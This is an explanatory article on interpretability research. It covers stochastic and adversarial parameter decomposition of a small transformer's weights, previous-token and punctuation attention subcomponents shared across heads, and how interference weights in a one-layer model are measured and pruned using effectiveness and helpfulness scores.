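In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues looked for shared behaviours without assuming that heads are the right units. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, six heads per layer and rotary embeddings, and split its weight matrices into thousands of small pieces that can span several heads. The model's MLPs have ordinary GELU neurons, so the study doesn't cover gated neurons.

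### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition means writing a model's weights as a sum of simpler parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted the parts to be simple and the model to need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each part in APD was as large as the whole model, which made the method computationally demanding.

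Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), uses much smaller parts and tests them by removing them at random. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this to pulling blocks from a Jenga tower without making it fall. For the four-layer model, the researchers added an adversary that searches for the most damaging parts to remove, and named the result adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

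VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It reads its input along v_c and writes along u_c, so it works like a neuron without an activation function. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition.

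There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, can be split into subcomponents that read and write along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the model's inputs always lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), VPD would choose the first decomposition, because it needs only one subcomponent per input while the second always needs both.

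### Masks that test which pieces matter

At every token position, a second neural network estimates the causal importance g_c of each subcomponent. An importance of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing all or part of it shouldn't change the output. Going by its published dimensions, this second network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

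VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. When g_c is 1, the mask is always 1. When g_c is 0, the mask equals r_c, so the subcomponent may be fully on, fully off or in between. The masked model should make nearly the same predictions whatever the values of r_c. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model has to manage without it.

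The unimportant subcomponents have to be removable in any combination, because the effects of two subcomponents can cancel. If one raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that removed every supposedly unimportant subcomponent at once would miss them. Removing only one changes the logit by 3.

The same requirement rules out a lookup table. Such a table would have a separate weight component for every training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text, and would mark all the other components as unimportant there. It would match the original model perfectly without revealing anything about how that model works, but it would fail when the masks switched on some of the other components.

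Trying every combination is impossible, so VPD draws some values of r_c at random and finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to damage the predictions as much as possible. Random masks alone weren't enough, because when the researchers trained a decomposition with only those, they could later find masks that made its predictions worse than random.

Five losses shape the result:

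| Loss | What it penalizes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | changed predictions under random masks | makes typical removals harmless and keeps training from stalling early |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changed predictions under the worst masks found | catches dependencies that random masks miss |
| Importance minimality | total causal importance | keeps the number of subcomponents used at each position small |
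| Frequency minimality | importance on many tokens | separates unrelated jobs that share a subcomponent |
| Delta penalty | the size of Δ | makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights |

Frequency minimality favours splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose each job occurs on 4 tokens in a batch. Splitting the subcomponent in two leaves the total importance at 8, so importance minimality doesn't favour it. The frequency loss multiplies the number of tokens n on which a subcomponent is important by log₂(1 + n). This loss is 8 · log₂ 9, or about 25.4, for the combined subcomponent, and 2 · 4 · log₂ 5, or about 18.6, for two separate ones.

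### The pieces of the four-layer model

The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model used about 205 of them at a typical position.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Used per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
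| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

They also varied the number of subcomponents available, from half the original number to four times as many. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive every time, using a slightly different counting method. The number of live subcomponents VPD finds therefore seems to depend more on the model than on how many are available. Transcoders given larger dictionaries, by contrast, used nearly all of the extra features, often by splitting one feature into several.

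The attention block in layer 1, the second layer, is especially compact, with 15 alive query subcomponents, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output. Each head's QK circuit is therefore approximately a sum over 15 × 48 = 720 query-key pairs, far fewer than the billions of entries in a full table of token pairs.

### One query and one key subcomponent

A subcomponent can span several heads because programmers store the query matrices of all six heads as one large matrix. A query subcomponent q has a single reading vector v_q for the whole layer, but its writing vector has a separate slice u_q,h for each head h. Key subcomponents work the same way. A query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k together add to the attention score of head h

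(v_q · x_i)(v_k · x_j) · (u_q,hᵀ R_Δ u_k,h)

where R_Δ is the rotation that RoPE applies for an offset of Δ (here the number of tokens back, not the leftover matrix). The first two factors depend on the text and are the same in every head. The last factor depends only on the head and the offset, and it is a sum of cosines like the one for a whole rotary head.

In a made-up example, a pair's two readings are always 1. The last factor is 5 cos(0.5(Δ − 1)) in head A and 2 cos(0.5(Δ − 2)) in head B.

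| Offset | Score in A | Attention in A | Score in B | Attention in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.39 | 24.8% | 1.08 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 5.00 | 45.8% | 1.76 | 26.4% |
| 2 | 4.39 | 24.8% | 2.00 | 33.7% |
| 3 | 2.70 | 4.6% | 1.76 | 26.4% |

Head A looks like a weak previous-token head, and head B attends further back and less sharply. Removing the one query subcomponent sets every score to zero, so each head would then give 25% of its attention to each of the four positions.

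Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar in layer 1. The model's clearest previous-token head is L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous position, but other heads in the layer also attend there. The layer's largest query subcomponent (316) is causally important at 96.7% of positions, and its largest key subcomponent (329) at 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in L1H1 and substantial weights in other heads. In L1H1 and several of the others, the interaction between the two subcomponents is strong at short offsets and weak or negative at long ones.

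This resembles the RoPE construction of a previous-token head and is consistent with the nearly uniform queries or keys that Cheng and colleagues found in much larger models.

To test whether the pair causes the behaviour, the researchers removed the query subcomponents one at a time and averaged the attention patterns over many prompts. Removing number 316 sharply reduced attention to recent positions in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing any of the others made no visible difference. However, number 316 also interacts with other key subcomponents, so this test doesn't isolate the pair. The researchers therefore recalculated the attention scores on individual prompts without the pair's contribution, and attention to recent positions disappeared in all the heads that had shown it.

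These tests are good evidence that the pair drives attention to recent tokens in several heads. It is less clear whether this is one mechanism or several similar ones. If each head had separately learned to attend to recent tokens, and all of them read the same nearly constant signal in the residual stream, their query weights would share a reading vector, so one rank-one subcomponent could hold the weights for all of them. VPD's losses would be lower with one subcomponent than with six, since all six would be in use at nearly every position.

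An earlier decomposition also found a single pair, in a much simpler model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. The model saw random tokens with a special token somewhere in the text and again at the end. It had to predict the token that had followed the special token's first appearance, which requires an induction circuit.

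The query and key matrices in the first layer each needed one subcomponent. The key subcomponent matched each token with the position vector of the next position, so that the following token attended to it. When Christensen and Smith left the position vector out of the query, attention to the previous token fell from 1.0 to 0.094.

The second layer's value matrix needed 11 subcomponents, about five of them at a time, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to predict. The model shows that a query–key pair is a natural unit for looking back one token, but it has only one head per layer, so it can't show whether a behaviour spreads across heads.

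### What the heads copy from recent tokens

Several heads that attend to the same recent tokens could be copying different information or making redundant copies. The researchers compared heads by the directions their OV circuits read and write. For each head, they calculated W_OVᵀ W_OV, which describes what the head reads, and W_OV W_OVᵀ, which describes what it writes. They then flattened each matrix into a vector and took the cosine similarity between pairs of heads. The similarity is 1 if two heads read the same directions with the same relative strengths, and 0 if the directions are all perpendicular.

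Two random heads of this size have an expected similarity of

d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128 / 897 ≈ 0.14

where d_model is the width of the stream. The stream varies much more along some directions than others, so the researchers weighted each direction by its variation and estimated a new random baseline by simulation.

They compared the five heads in layer 1 that seem to take part in the behaviour, leaving out L1H4. The heads' reading directions were about as similar to each other as those of random heads, or slightly less. Their writing directions were about as similar as expected by chance, or slightly more. L1H1 overlapped with L1H0 and L1H2 roughly as much as expected by chance, and considerably less with the others.

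The researchers take this as weak evidence that the heads read different information about recent tokens. One head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, while five heads with no overlap could read 640. But unrelated heads would also overlap at roughly the chance level, so most of these results don't show that training divided the work among the heads. The below-chance overlaps with L1H1 are the most suggestive.

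Editing a model shows more directly what one of its parts does. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) adapted parameter decomposition to find only the subcomponents that a model needs for chosen inputs, leaving everything else in the Δ matrices. They decomposed the weights that a 12-layer model uses for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd".

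One attention block contains two value subcomponents that copy information from the second-to-last token to the last, one for the prompt "import numpy as" and one for "import pandas as". After the writing vectors of these two subcomponents were exchanged, along with those of a pair in the same layer's MLP, the edited models continued the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", while predictions on most other text barely changed. The training of the decomposition doesn't reward this kind of exchange, so its success is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something in the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that short memorized phrases are an easy target.

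### Looking back to the last punctuation mark

Query subcomponent 316 also takes part in a second behaviour in layer 1. Key subcomponent 119, which is causally important at 16% of positions, responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Its interaction with 316 is strongest at longer offsets, so the same query subcomponent directs attention to nearby tokens in general and to punctuation further back.

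L1H0 and L1H5 attend to punctuation a few tokens back, and L1H4 can attend to it from much further away. L1H2 attends to it only weakly and over a very short range. In L1H1, the interaction mainly makes punctuation marks attend to themselves. The clearest previous-token head therefore does at least two things, which helps explain why only 60% of its attention goes to the previous token.

The value subcomponents most often active together with key subcomponent 119 suggest what these heads copy. In the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, automatically generated labels describe several of them as responding to opening brackets and quotation marks, closing delimiters, commas and semicolons, or newlines and indentation. A model could use this information to close a bracket or keep track of whether it is inside a quotation. The researchers didn't trace which later components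 use it.

Separate query subcomponents for the two behaviours may have offered little advantage in VPD. Almost every position has a punctuation mark somewhere before it, so both subcomponents would be in use nearly everywhere, and both would count towards the losses.

A third behaviour is less widely spread. Query subcomponent 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and key subcomponent 218 responds to "it". Together they make the verb attend back to "it", mostly in L1H3, slightly in L1H5 and hardly at all in the other heads. The pair isn't very precise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Calling L1H3 the head responsible for this behaviour would be only slightly wrong, but calling L1H1 the previous-token head leaves out much of what happens in the layer.

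### How much of the model the pieces account for

The researchers also used the masks to measure how complete the decomposition is. They ran the model with different masks, without Δ, and measured its loss on new text. They then found the point in the model's original training when it had reached the same loss.

| Mask | Loss | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
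| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents nearly reproduce the original weights. But a model that uses only the roughly 205 subcomponents marked as important at each position performs about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. Measuring by training progress makes the shortfall look larger than the increase in loss does, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The researchers cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that scored 10% on the training measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that such comparisons assume the two models were trained about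 equally efficiently.

Transcoders are a closer comparison because the researchers trained them on the same model. Transcoders trained on the model's final predictions could do better than VPD when they replaced every MLP layer, raising the loss by as little as 0.18 if the test conditions matched those in training. When the conditions differed, for instance because each transcoder received the errors of earlier ones, their loss increases were 3 to 20 times as large. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, whereas VPD only switches parts of the original weights on and off.

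Adversarial masks give a much worse result. The researchers measured how far the masked model's predictions differed from the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The adversary could change only subcomponents that weren't fully important.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
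| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than uniform guessing. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are evidently very important.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may not be desirable. In superposition, unused mechanisms still add a little noise to the output. If 10,000 of them each changed a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, the changes would cancel, but an adversary that removed all the downward ones would raise the logit by 50. A decomposition vulnerable to this attack could still describe how the model normally works. To make such attacks harder, they evaluated the decomposition with one set of r values for a whole batch of texts, so that the adversary couldn't adapt to the noise in each text.

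This explains why some sensitivity is acceptable, but not how much. The researchers suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the ablations people are likely to make when studying or editing a model. They say they have no fully satisfying answer, and expect much higher robustness to be possible.

Training runs with different random seeds also produce different subcomponents. When the researchers matched the most similar subcomponents across runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing vectors and 0.52 for reading vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. The researchers point out that a network may have several equally valid decompositions. If so, the exact boundaries between subcomponents matter less. These averages don't show whether the previous-token pair would reappear in another run.

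Targeted decompositions were more consistent. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied their method twice to the four-layer model, again with the two Python prompts, and the reading vectors from the two runs agreed closely. The writing vectors of the query and key subcomponents, which determine how a pair's interaction depends on the offset, agreed slightly less well.

### Other ways to divide an attention layer

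Other researchers have questioned whether the attention head is the right unit of analysis without decomposing all of a model's weights. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis of attention superposition, in which several heads may share one unit of attention and one head may contain several units. There is some evidence that one head can contain several units, since the heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also take part in completing acronyms and in copying.

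The paper's method trains a replacement for the attention layer, made of many small attention units, only a few of which are active at a time. About 25% of the learned units were spread across several of the original heads, which suggests that most units belong mainly to one head. In layer 1 of the four-layer model, by contrast, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. The two results aren't directly comparable, because VPD subcomponents span all heads by default and may have small weights in heads where they do very little. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the spread of the weights as only weak evidence.

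A simpler option is to divide each head into singular directions. Singular value decomposition writes a head's QK circuit as

W_QK = Σ_k s_k a_k b_kᵀ

where the a_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the b_k. The strengths s_k show which pairs of directions matter most to the matrix. This requires no training or text, and the result is essentially unique. But the directions mix overlapping features, just as the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer do, and there can't be more of them than the head has dimensions. Decomposing each head separately also can't reveal what several heads share.

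In their toy induction model, Christensen and Smith found that SPD needed fewer rank-one pieces than a method based on singular directions to match the original predictions. Singular directions best approximate a matrix with a given number of pieces, but a good approximation of the matrix doesn't necessarily preserve the model's behaviour well.

It is unclear whether VPD's pieces remain readable in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* proposes a related method, ASPD, that ties each weight component to a feature of the model's activations. It trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, while VPD relies on the model's final predictions. To compare the two, the researchers showed a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. On an MLP matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded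 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% of the time for VPD, which is chance level.

In the four-layer model, VPD performed about as well as transcoders on a similar test, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The Gemma comparison covers one matrix, and the researchers who ran it chose the training settings for both methods. They also left the ablation losses out of ASPD after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. ASPD's components may therefore be easier to read, but its training doesn't require the model to keep working when any combination of the inactive components is removed.

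## Large weights that do not affect predictions

Some of a transformer's largest virtual weights connect tokens or features that never occur together, and others make the predictions worse. These interference weights make it harder to read a model from its weights, for instance by vocabulary projection, because a large weight is not necessarily one that matters. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights are the fundamental bottleneck in explaining a model's circuits across all inputs.

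Turner, Wu and Batson identified individual interference weights in their one-layer language model and measured each one's effect on the predictions. Their results show how reliably a weight's size indicates its effect, and how much of a model is left to explain after removing the weights that don't affect predictions.

### How a useful weight leaks into others

A made-up model with a two-dimensional residual stream needs a strong weight from "sol" to "utions", to complete "solutions", and a weaker one from "IN" to "E".

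| Current token | Embedding | Weight to "utions", unembedding (10, 0) | Weight to "E", unembedding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sol | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| IN | (0.3, 0.95) | 3 | 0.95 |

The largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", but it serves no purpose and exists only because the embeddings of "IN" and "sol" overlap. The model could make the two embeddings perpendicular if they were its only tokens, but some overlap is unavoidable with 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions. Moving one embedding to fix one weight also disturbs thousands of others.

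Chris Olah described the general case in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Suppose a model without any crowding would have a weight W*_ij from feature i to feature j. In the crowded model, that weight also adds to the connection from every other feature k to every other feature l, by

W*_ij · (x_i · x_k) · (y_j · y_l)

where the x vectors are the directions of the source features and the y vectors those of the targets, all of length one. A weight therefore leaks into another only if both their sources and their targets overlap. In the example, the leak is 10 × 0.3 × 1 = 3. Olah noticed that leaks between weights can also be useful, whereas overlap between features seems always to do harm. For example, two similar tokens may need similar continuations.

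*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that we can think of a small network as imitating an imagined larger one that has the same features but no interference. A researcher reading weights would like to see the larger network's weights, but the real model's virtual weights mix those with interference.

### Six families of virtual weights

To study every connection, Turner and colleagues rewrote their model in terms of units they might be able to interpret. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. Exactly two of these 5,120 entries are active at any point in a text. The outputs are the 4,096 logits. Between the inputs and outputs, a transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP's 1,024 ReLU neurons. Every connection among these units belongs to one of six families. In the table, E is the matrix of all token and position vectors, and W_enc and W_dec hold the transcoder's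 reading and writing vectors. The counts follow from the matrix sizes.

| Family | Matrix product | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | W_U E | 20.97 |
| Tokens to features | W_enc E | 20.97 |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 16.78 |
| Attention scores, four heads | Eᵀ W_QK E | 104.86 |
| Tokens to logits through a head | W_U W_OV E | 83.89 |
| Tokens to features through a head | W_enc W_OV E | 83.89 |

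("Tokens" includes positions.) Together they make up the model's 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times its number of parameters, because each pair of units now has its own weight.

The expanded model makes the same predictions as the original. Its weights are fixed products of matrices because the model has no normalization. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the softmax in each head and the threshold below which a transcoder feature is off. The transcoder reproduces the MLP imperfectly, so the researchers correct the logits for its error at every position. In the measurements below, they do not attribute this error to any weight.

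### The last letter of ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes the titles of academic papers in capitals, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting the final "E" after the token "IN". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into its three paths and found that none gives "E" the highest score. The direct path from the current token and position gives the highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly high.

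Some of these scores look like mistakes. "ACETYLCHOLINATION" isn't a word, and "ely" is in lower case. The strangest is in the direct path, where the largest weight from the token "IN" alone goes to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it increases the loss.

This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because the weight is a dot product between an embedding vector and an unembedding vector whose meanings are both known. Gradient descent could not adjust this weight independently of others. Increasing it alone would not have reduced the loss, so its large value is most plausibly a by-product of other weights that are useful to the model.

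### Measuring what a weight does

A weight can be unimportant either because it has no noticeable effect on the output or because its effect doesn't improve the predictions. Turner and colleagues measure the two cases separately.

Effectiveness is how far the model's output probabilities would move if a researcher removed the weight. The researchers estimate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities as

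effectiveness = ½ · average over text of Var_p(a)

where a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. It is a variance because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. In matrix form it is aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, so the paper calls the measure Fisher effectiveness. A weight w that goes to a single logit j has

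effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the weight's source. For a token, s is 1 where the token is present and 0 elsewhere.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when a researcher removes the weight. For a weight to a single logit it is the average of

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the next token is j, and 0 otherwise)

A positive value means that the model predicts better with the weight than without it. Here are three made-up weights, with both measures at a position where the source is active:

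| Target token | Weight | Model's probability | How often it follows | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by other paths | 3 | 0.001% | never | 0.000045 | −0.0000095 |
| Plausible | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Overestimated | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.020 | −0.032 |

The first weight is six times as large as the others, but its effect is several hundred times smaller because other paths have already made its target so unlikely that raising the logit hardly matters. The second and third weights have the same effectiveness, but one improves predictions and the other makes them worse.

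Effectiveness approximates the helpfulness a weight would have if each token followed as often as the model predicts. A positive weight is harmful when the model overestimates the weight's target where the source is active, as in the last row. Effectiveness can't detect this because its formula doesn't use the actual next token.

The first row resembles the weight from "IN" to "utions", whose effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also upper-case endings that are easy to pronounce after "IN".

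### Why size is a poor guide

The weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, and a typical one is about a third as large as the largest. Their effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness grows with the square of the weight, so a threefold difference in size accounts for only a factor of nine. Since these weights all have the same source, the remaining factor of about a thousand must come from the probabilities of their targets. Those probabilities depend on everything else in the model, and a researcher can't determine them from the weight.

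A weight's size is an even poorer guide to its helpfulness, because a weight of any size can push predictions in the wrong direction. Turner and colleagues found only a weak relationship between size and helpfulness among the weights from "IN". More effective weights are more clearly either helpful or harmful, and the most effective ones are helpful. The distribution has no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so researchers have to choose where to put the cutoff.

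Computing effectiveness takes fairly little compute in a model this small. In the formula for a single logit, the average doesn't involve w, so the researchers ran the model over the text once, kept a running sum for every source and target, and multiplied by w²/2 at the end. Weights into a transcoder feature take more work. A simple gradient is zero whenever the feature is off, so it would miss a negative weight that keeps the feature off. The researchers therefore recalculated the feature's activation without the weight at every position where the weight's source was active.

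Attention scores need yet another formula. Suppose a head gives position k a share A of its attention, and a weight w contributes to that score. Without the weight, the head's direct contribution to the logits would change by

((r − 1)/r) · (v_k − v̄), where r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−w))

Here v_k is what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to position k, and v̄ is what it actually adds. If the head would copy the same thing from every position, v_k equals v̄ and even a large attention weight has no effect. The complete formula also includes the effect on the transcoder features. To simplify, it assumes that no feature turns on or off and treats repeated uses of one weight in the same text as independent.

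Measuring helpfulness takes little compute only for weights that connect directly to a logit. For the other families, each weight has to be removed and the model run again. It also takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average, because a weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Even weights that clearly help on average made the loss worse in many batches of 16,384 tokens. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness on samples of weights, using a billion tokens for each sample.

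### A Chinese feature and a French one

Large weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights are for the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are for tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the list. A researcher who projected the out vector onto the vocabulary would have interpreted this feature correctly.

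The same method would fail for a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Turner and colleagues found these weights to be ineffective or harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But some of the most harmful weights are also quite effective, so they remain near the top, mixed with the helpful ones.

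A researcher cannot tell from the two raw lists which one to trust. The Chinese list is coherent, which is some evidence in its favour, but anyone who accepts only coherent lists will discard units like the French feature, whose useful weights are further down its list.

### Position weights that cancel out

A third feature fires on newlines, although the newline token's weight into it is small. Its 50 strongest activations are all inside blocks of repeated declarations, like those that list class members in Java or C#. The largest positive weights into the feature come from positions. The strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, although the feature fires weakly on some of them.

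The feature does not depend on how far into a text a newline is, despite its large position weights, because position information also arrives through the attention heads with almost exactly the opposite effect. Over 271 texts, Turner and colleagues found that each increase of 1 in the direct input from positions went with a decrease of 0.993 in the input through the heads. The two inputs add up to a nearly constant amount, at most about 30% of what the feature needs to fire.

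The input from tokens determines whether the feature fires. In code, both newlines and whitespace attend to tokens such as "public" and ");", which push the feature towards its threshold by a similar amount in each case. The direct weights then suppress the feature on whitespace. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attention adds 5 inside a declaration block and the feature needs 3 to fire. On a newline with a direct weight of 0.2, the total is 5.2 and the feature fires. On a whitespace token with a direct weight of −4, the total is only 1 and it doesn't. Outside such a block, attention adds too little for the feature to fire on either token.

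The most effective weights into this feature come from newlines and whitespace, so sorting by effectiveness led the researchers to the explanation. But the cancellation is a separate difficulty from interference. A researcher who read only the direct weights would have missed it, because a list of single weights can't show that two families offset each other.

### Removing the least effective weights

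If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a much smaller model to explain. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for training or for scoring the weights. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing over the vocabulary.

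| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

Removing 85% of the weights loses only about 1.4% of the model's advantage over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. This held for every family of weights except negative weights from features to logits. But the smallest pruned model in the table still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When only 1% of the weights were kept, roughly matching the original's parameter count, the pruned model performed much worse.

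The test text came from the same collection as the training text, so these results don't show that the removed weights are safe to ignore on all inputs. An unusual input could activate a source in a context where its target is plausible. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that researchers checking whether a model is aligned can mostly ignore these weights, but aren't convinced.

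### How many weights are helpful

A better way of choosing weights might leave a smaller model. To estimate the limit, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average over the text, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. If the sample is representative, keeping every helpful weight would leave almost 158 million.

That requirement is very strict, since most of these weights help only a little. If the model's whole advantage over uniform guessing were divided equally among its weights, each would account for about 0.000000015 nats, and with a billion tokens even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore also added up the helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample and asked how many weights they would need to preserve most of that total.

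| Weights kept | Share of all weights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for 90% of total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |
| Enough for 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| All with positive mean helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million |

The 90% figure is more encouraging, although 8 million weights is still nearly three times the size of the original model. The figure depends on fewer than 200 of the sampled weights, so it could change noticeably with another sample. It is also based on summing the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing many together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum, for example if two weights have the same function and either would be enough.

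Harmful weights are almost as common as helpful ones, but in the sample the helpful weights had about 13 times as much combined effect. A second sample of 1,111 weights included more of the most and least effective ones. In it, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts strong pressure on the model to correct a weight that does a lot of damage, but very little to correct one like "IN" to "utions".

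### From a toy model to coactivation scores

A year earlier, Olah and colleagues had studied interference weights in a small network trained on data they created with the rule y = ReLU(Ax + v). The matrix A links 128 input features to 128 output features, and most of its entries are zero. The network had to imitate this rule while passing everything through 16 dimensions. Because they knew A, they could compare the network's virtual weights with the ones it should have had.

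Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. In a simpler version of the toy model, comparing the network with a second one trained from a different random seed helped to distinguish the two kinds of weight. The real weights were large in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

The toy model also showed that "interference weight" can be defined in two ways. One definition treats interference as the difference between a weight's actual and ideal values, so a single weight may be part real and part interference. The other classifies each weight by whether removing it increases the loss. Turner and colleagues use the second definition because nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model.

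Both definitions are too expensive for large models, so researchers use cheaper scores that depend on which units are active together. The simplest is expected residual attribution (ERA), which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already used:

ERA = (virtual weight) × average of (source activation, counted only where the target is active)

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to larger models and added a version, TWERA, that gives more importance to places where the target is strongly active:

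TWERA = (virtual weight) × average of (source activation × target activation) / average of (target activation)

Both scores are zero for two features that are never active together, however large the weight between them. The researchers had found many such pairs over millions of tokens of text. They suspected interference but hadn't measured the effect on the loss.

These scores can miss inhibition. If a strong negative weight always keeps its target off, the two units are never active together, so the weight scores zero even though it affects the target. Most of what the direct weights do in the newline feature is inhibition of this kind. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness measure can detect it because they recalculate each feature's activation without the weight. Otherwise they found effectiveness and a version of ERA to be quite similar, and they don't consider the change of measure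 important.

Other papers also combine geometry with activity, but for different units. *Weights Read and Write Features* ranks connections between pieces of weight matrices by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how strongly they take part in processing the same text. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures interference between two features by multiplying the dot product of their directions by the average product of their activations, so features that overlap heavily but never occur together count as not interfering.

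### A better filter or a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that their model is still dense when written in terms of tokens and transcoder features, and they suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better. They recommend looking for a better set of units (a basis) in which to write the same model.

Grouping tokens could greatly reduce the number of weights needed. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word raises the logits of 2,000 tokens that begin one. With single tokens as the units, this takes 2 million weights, and a filter that keeps helpful weights can't remove any because they all help. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 3,001 weights: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two, and 2,000 out of the second. Turner and colleagues mention this kind of grouping, as well as grouping by language or part of speech,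 but didn't test any.

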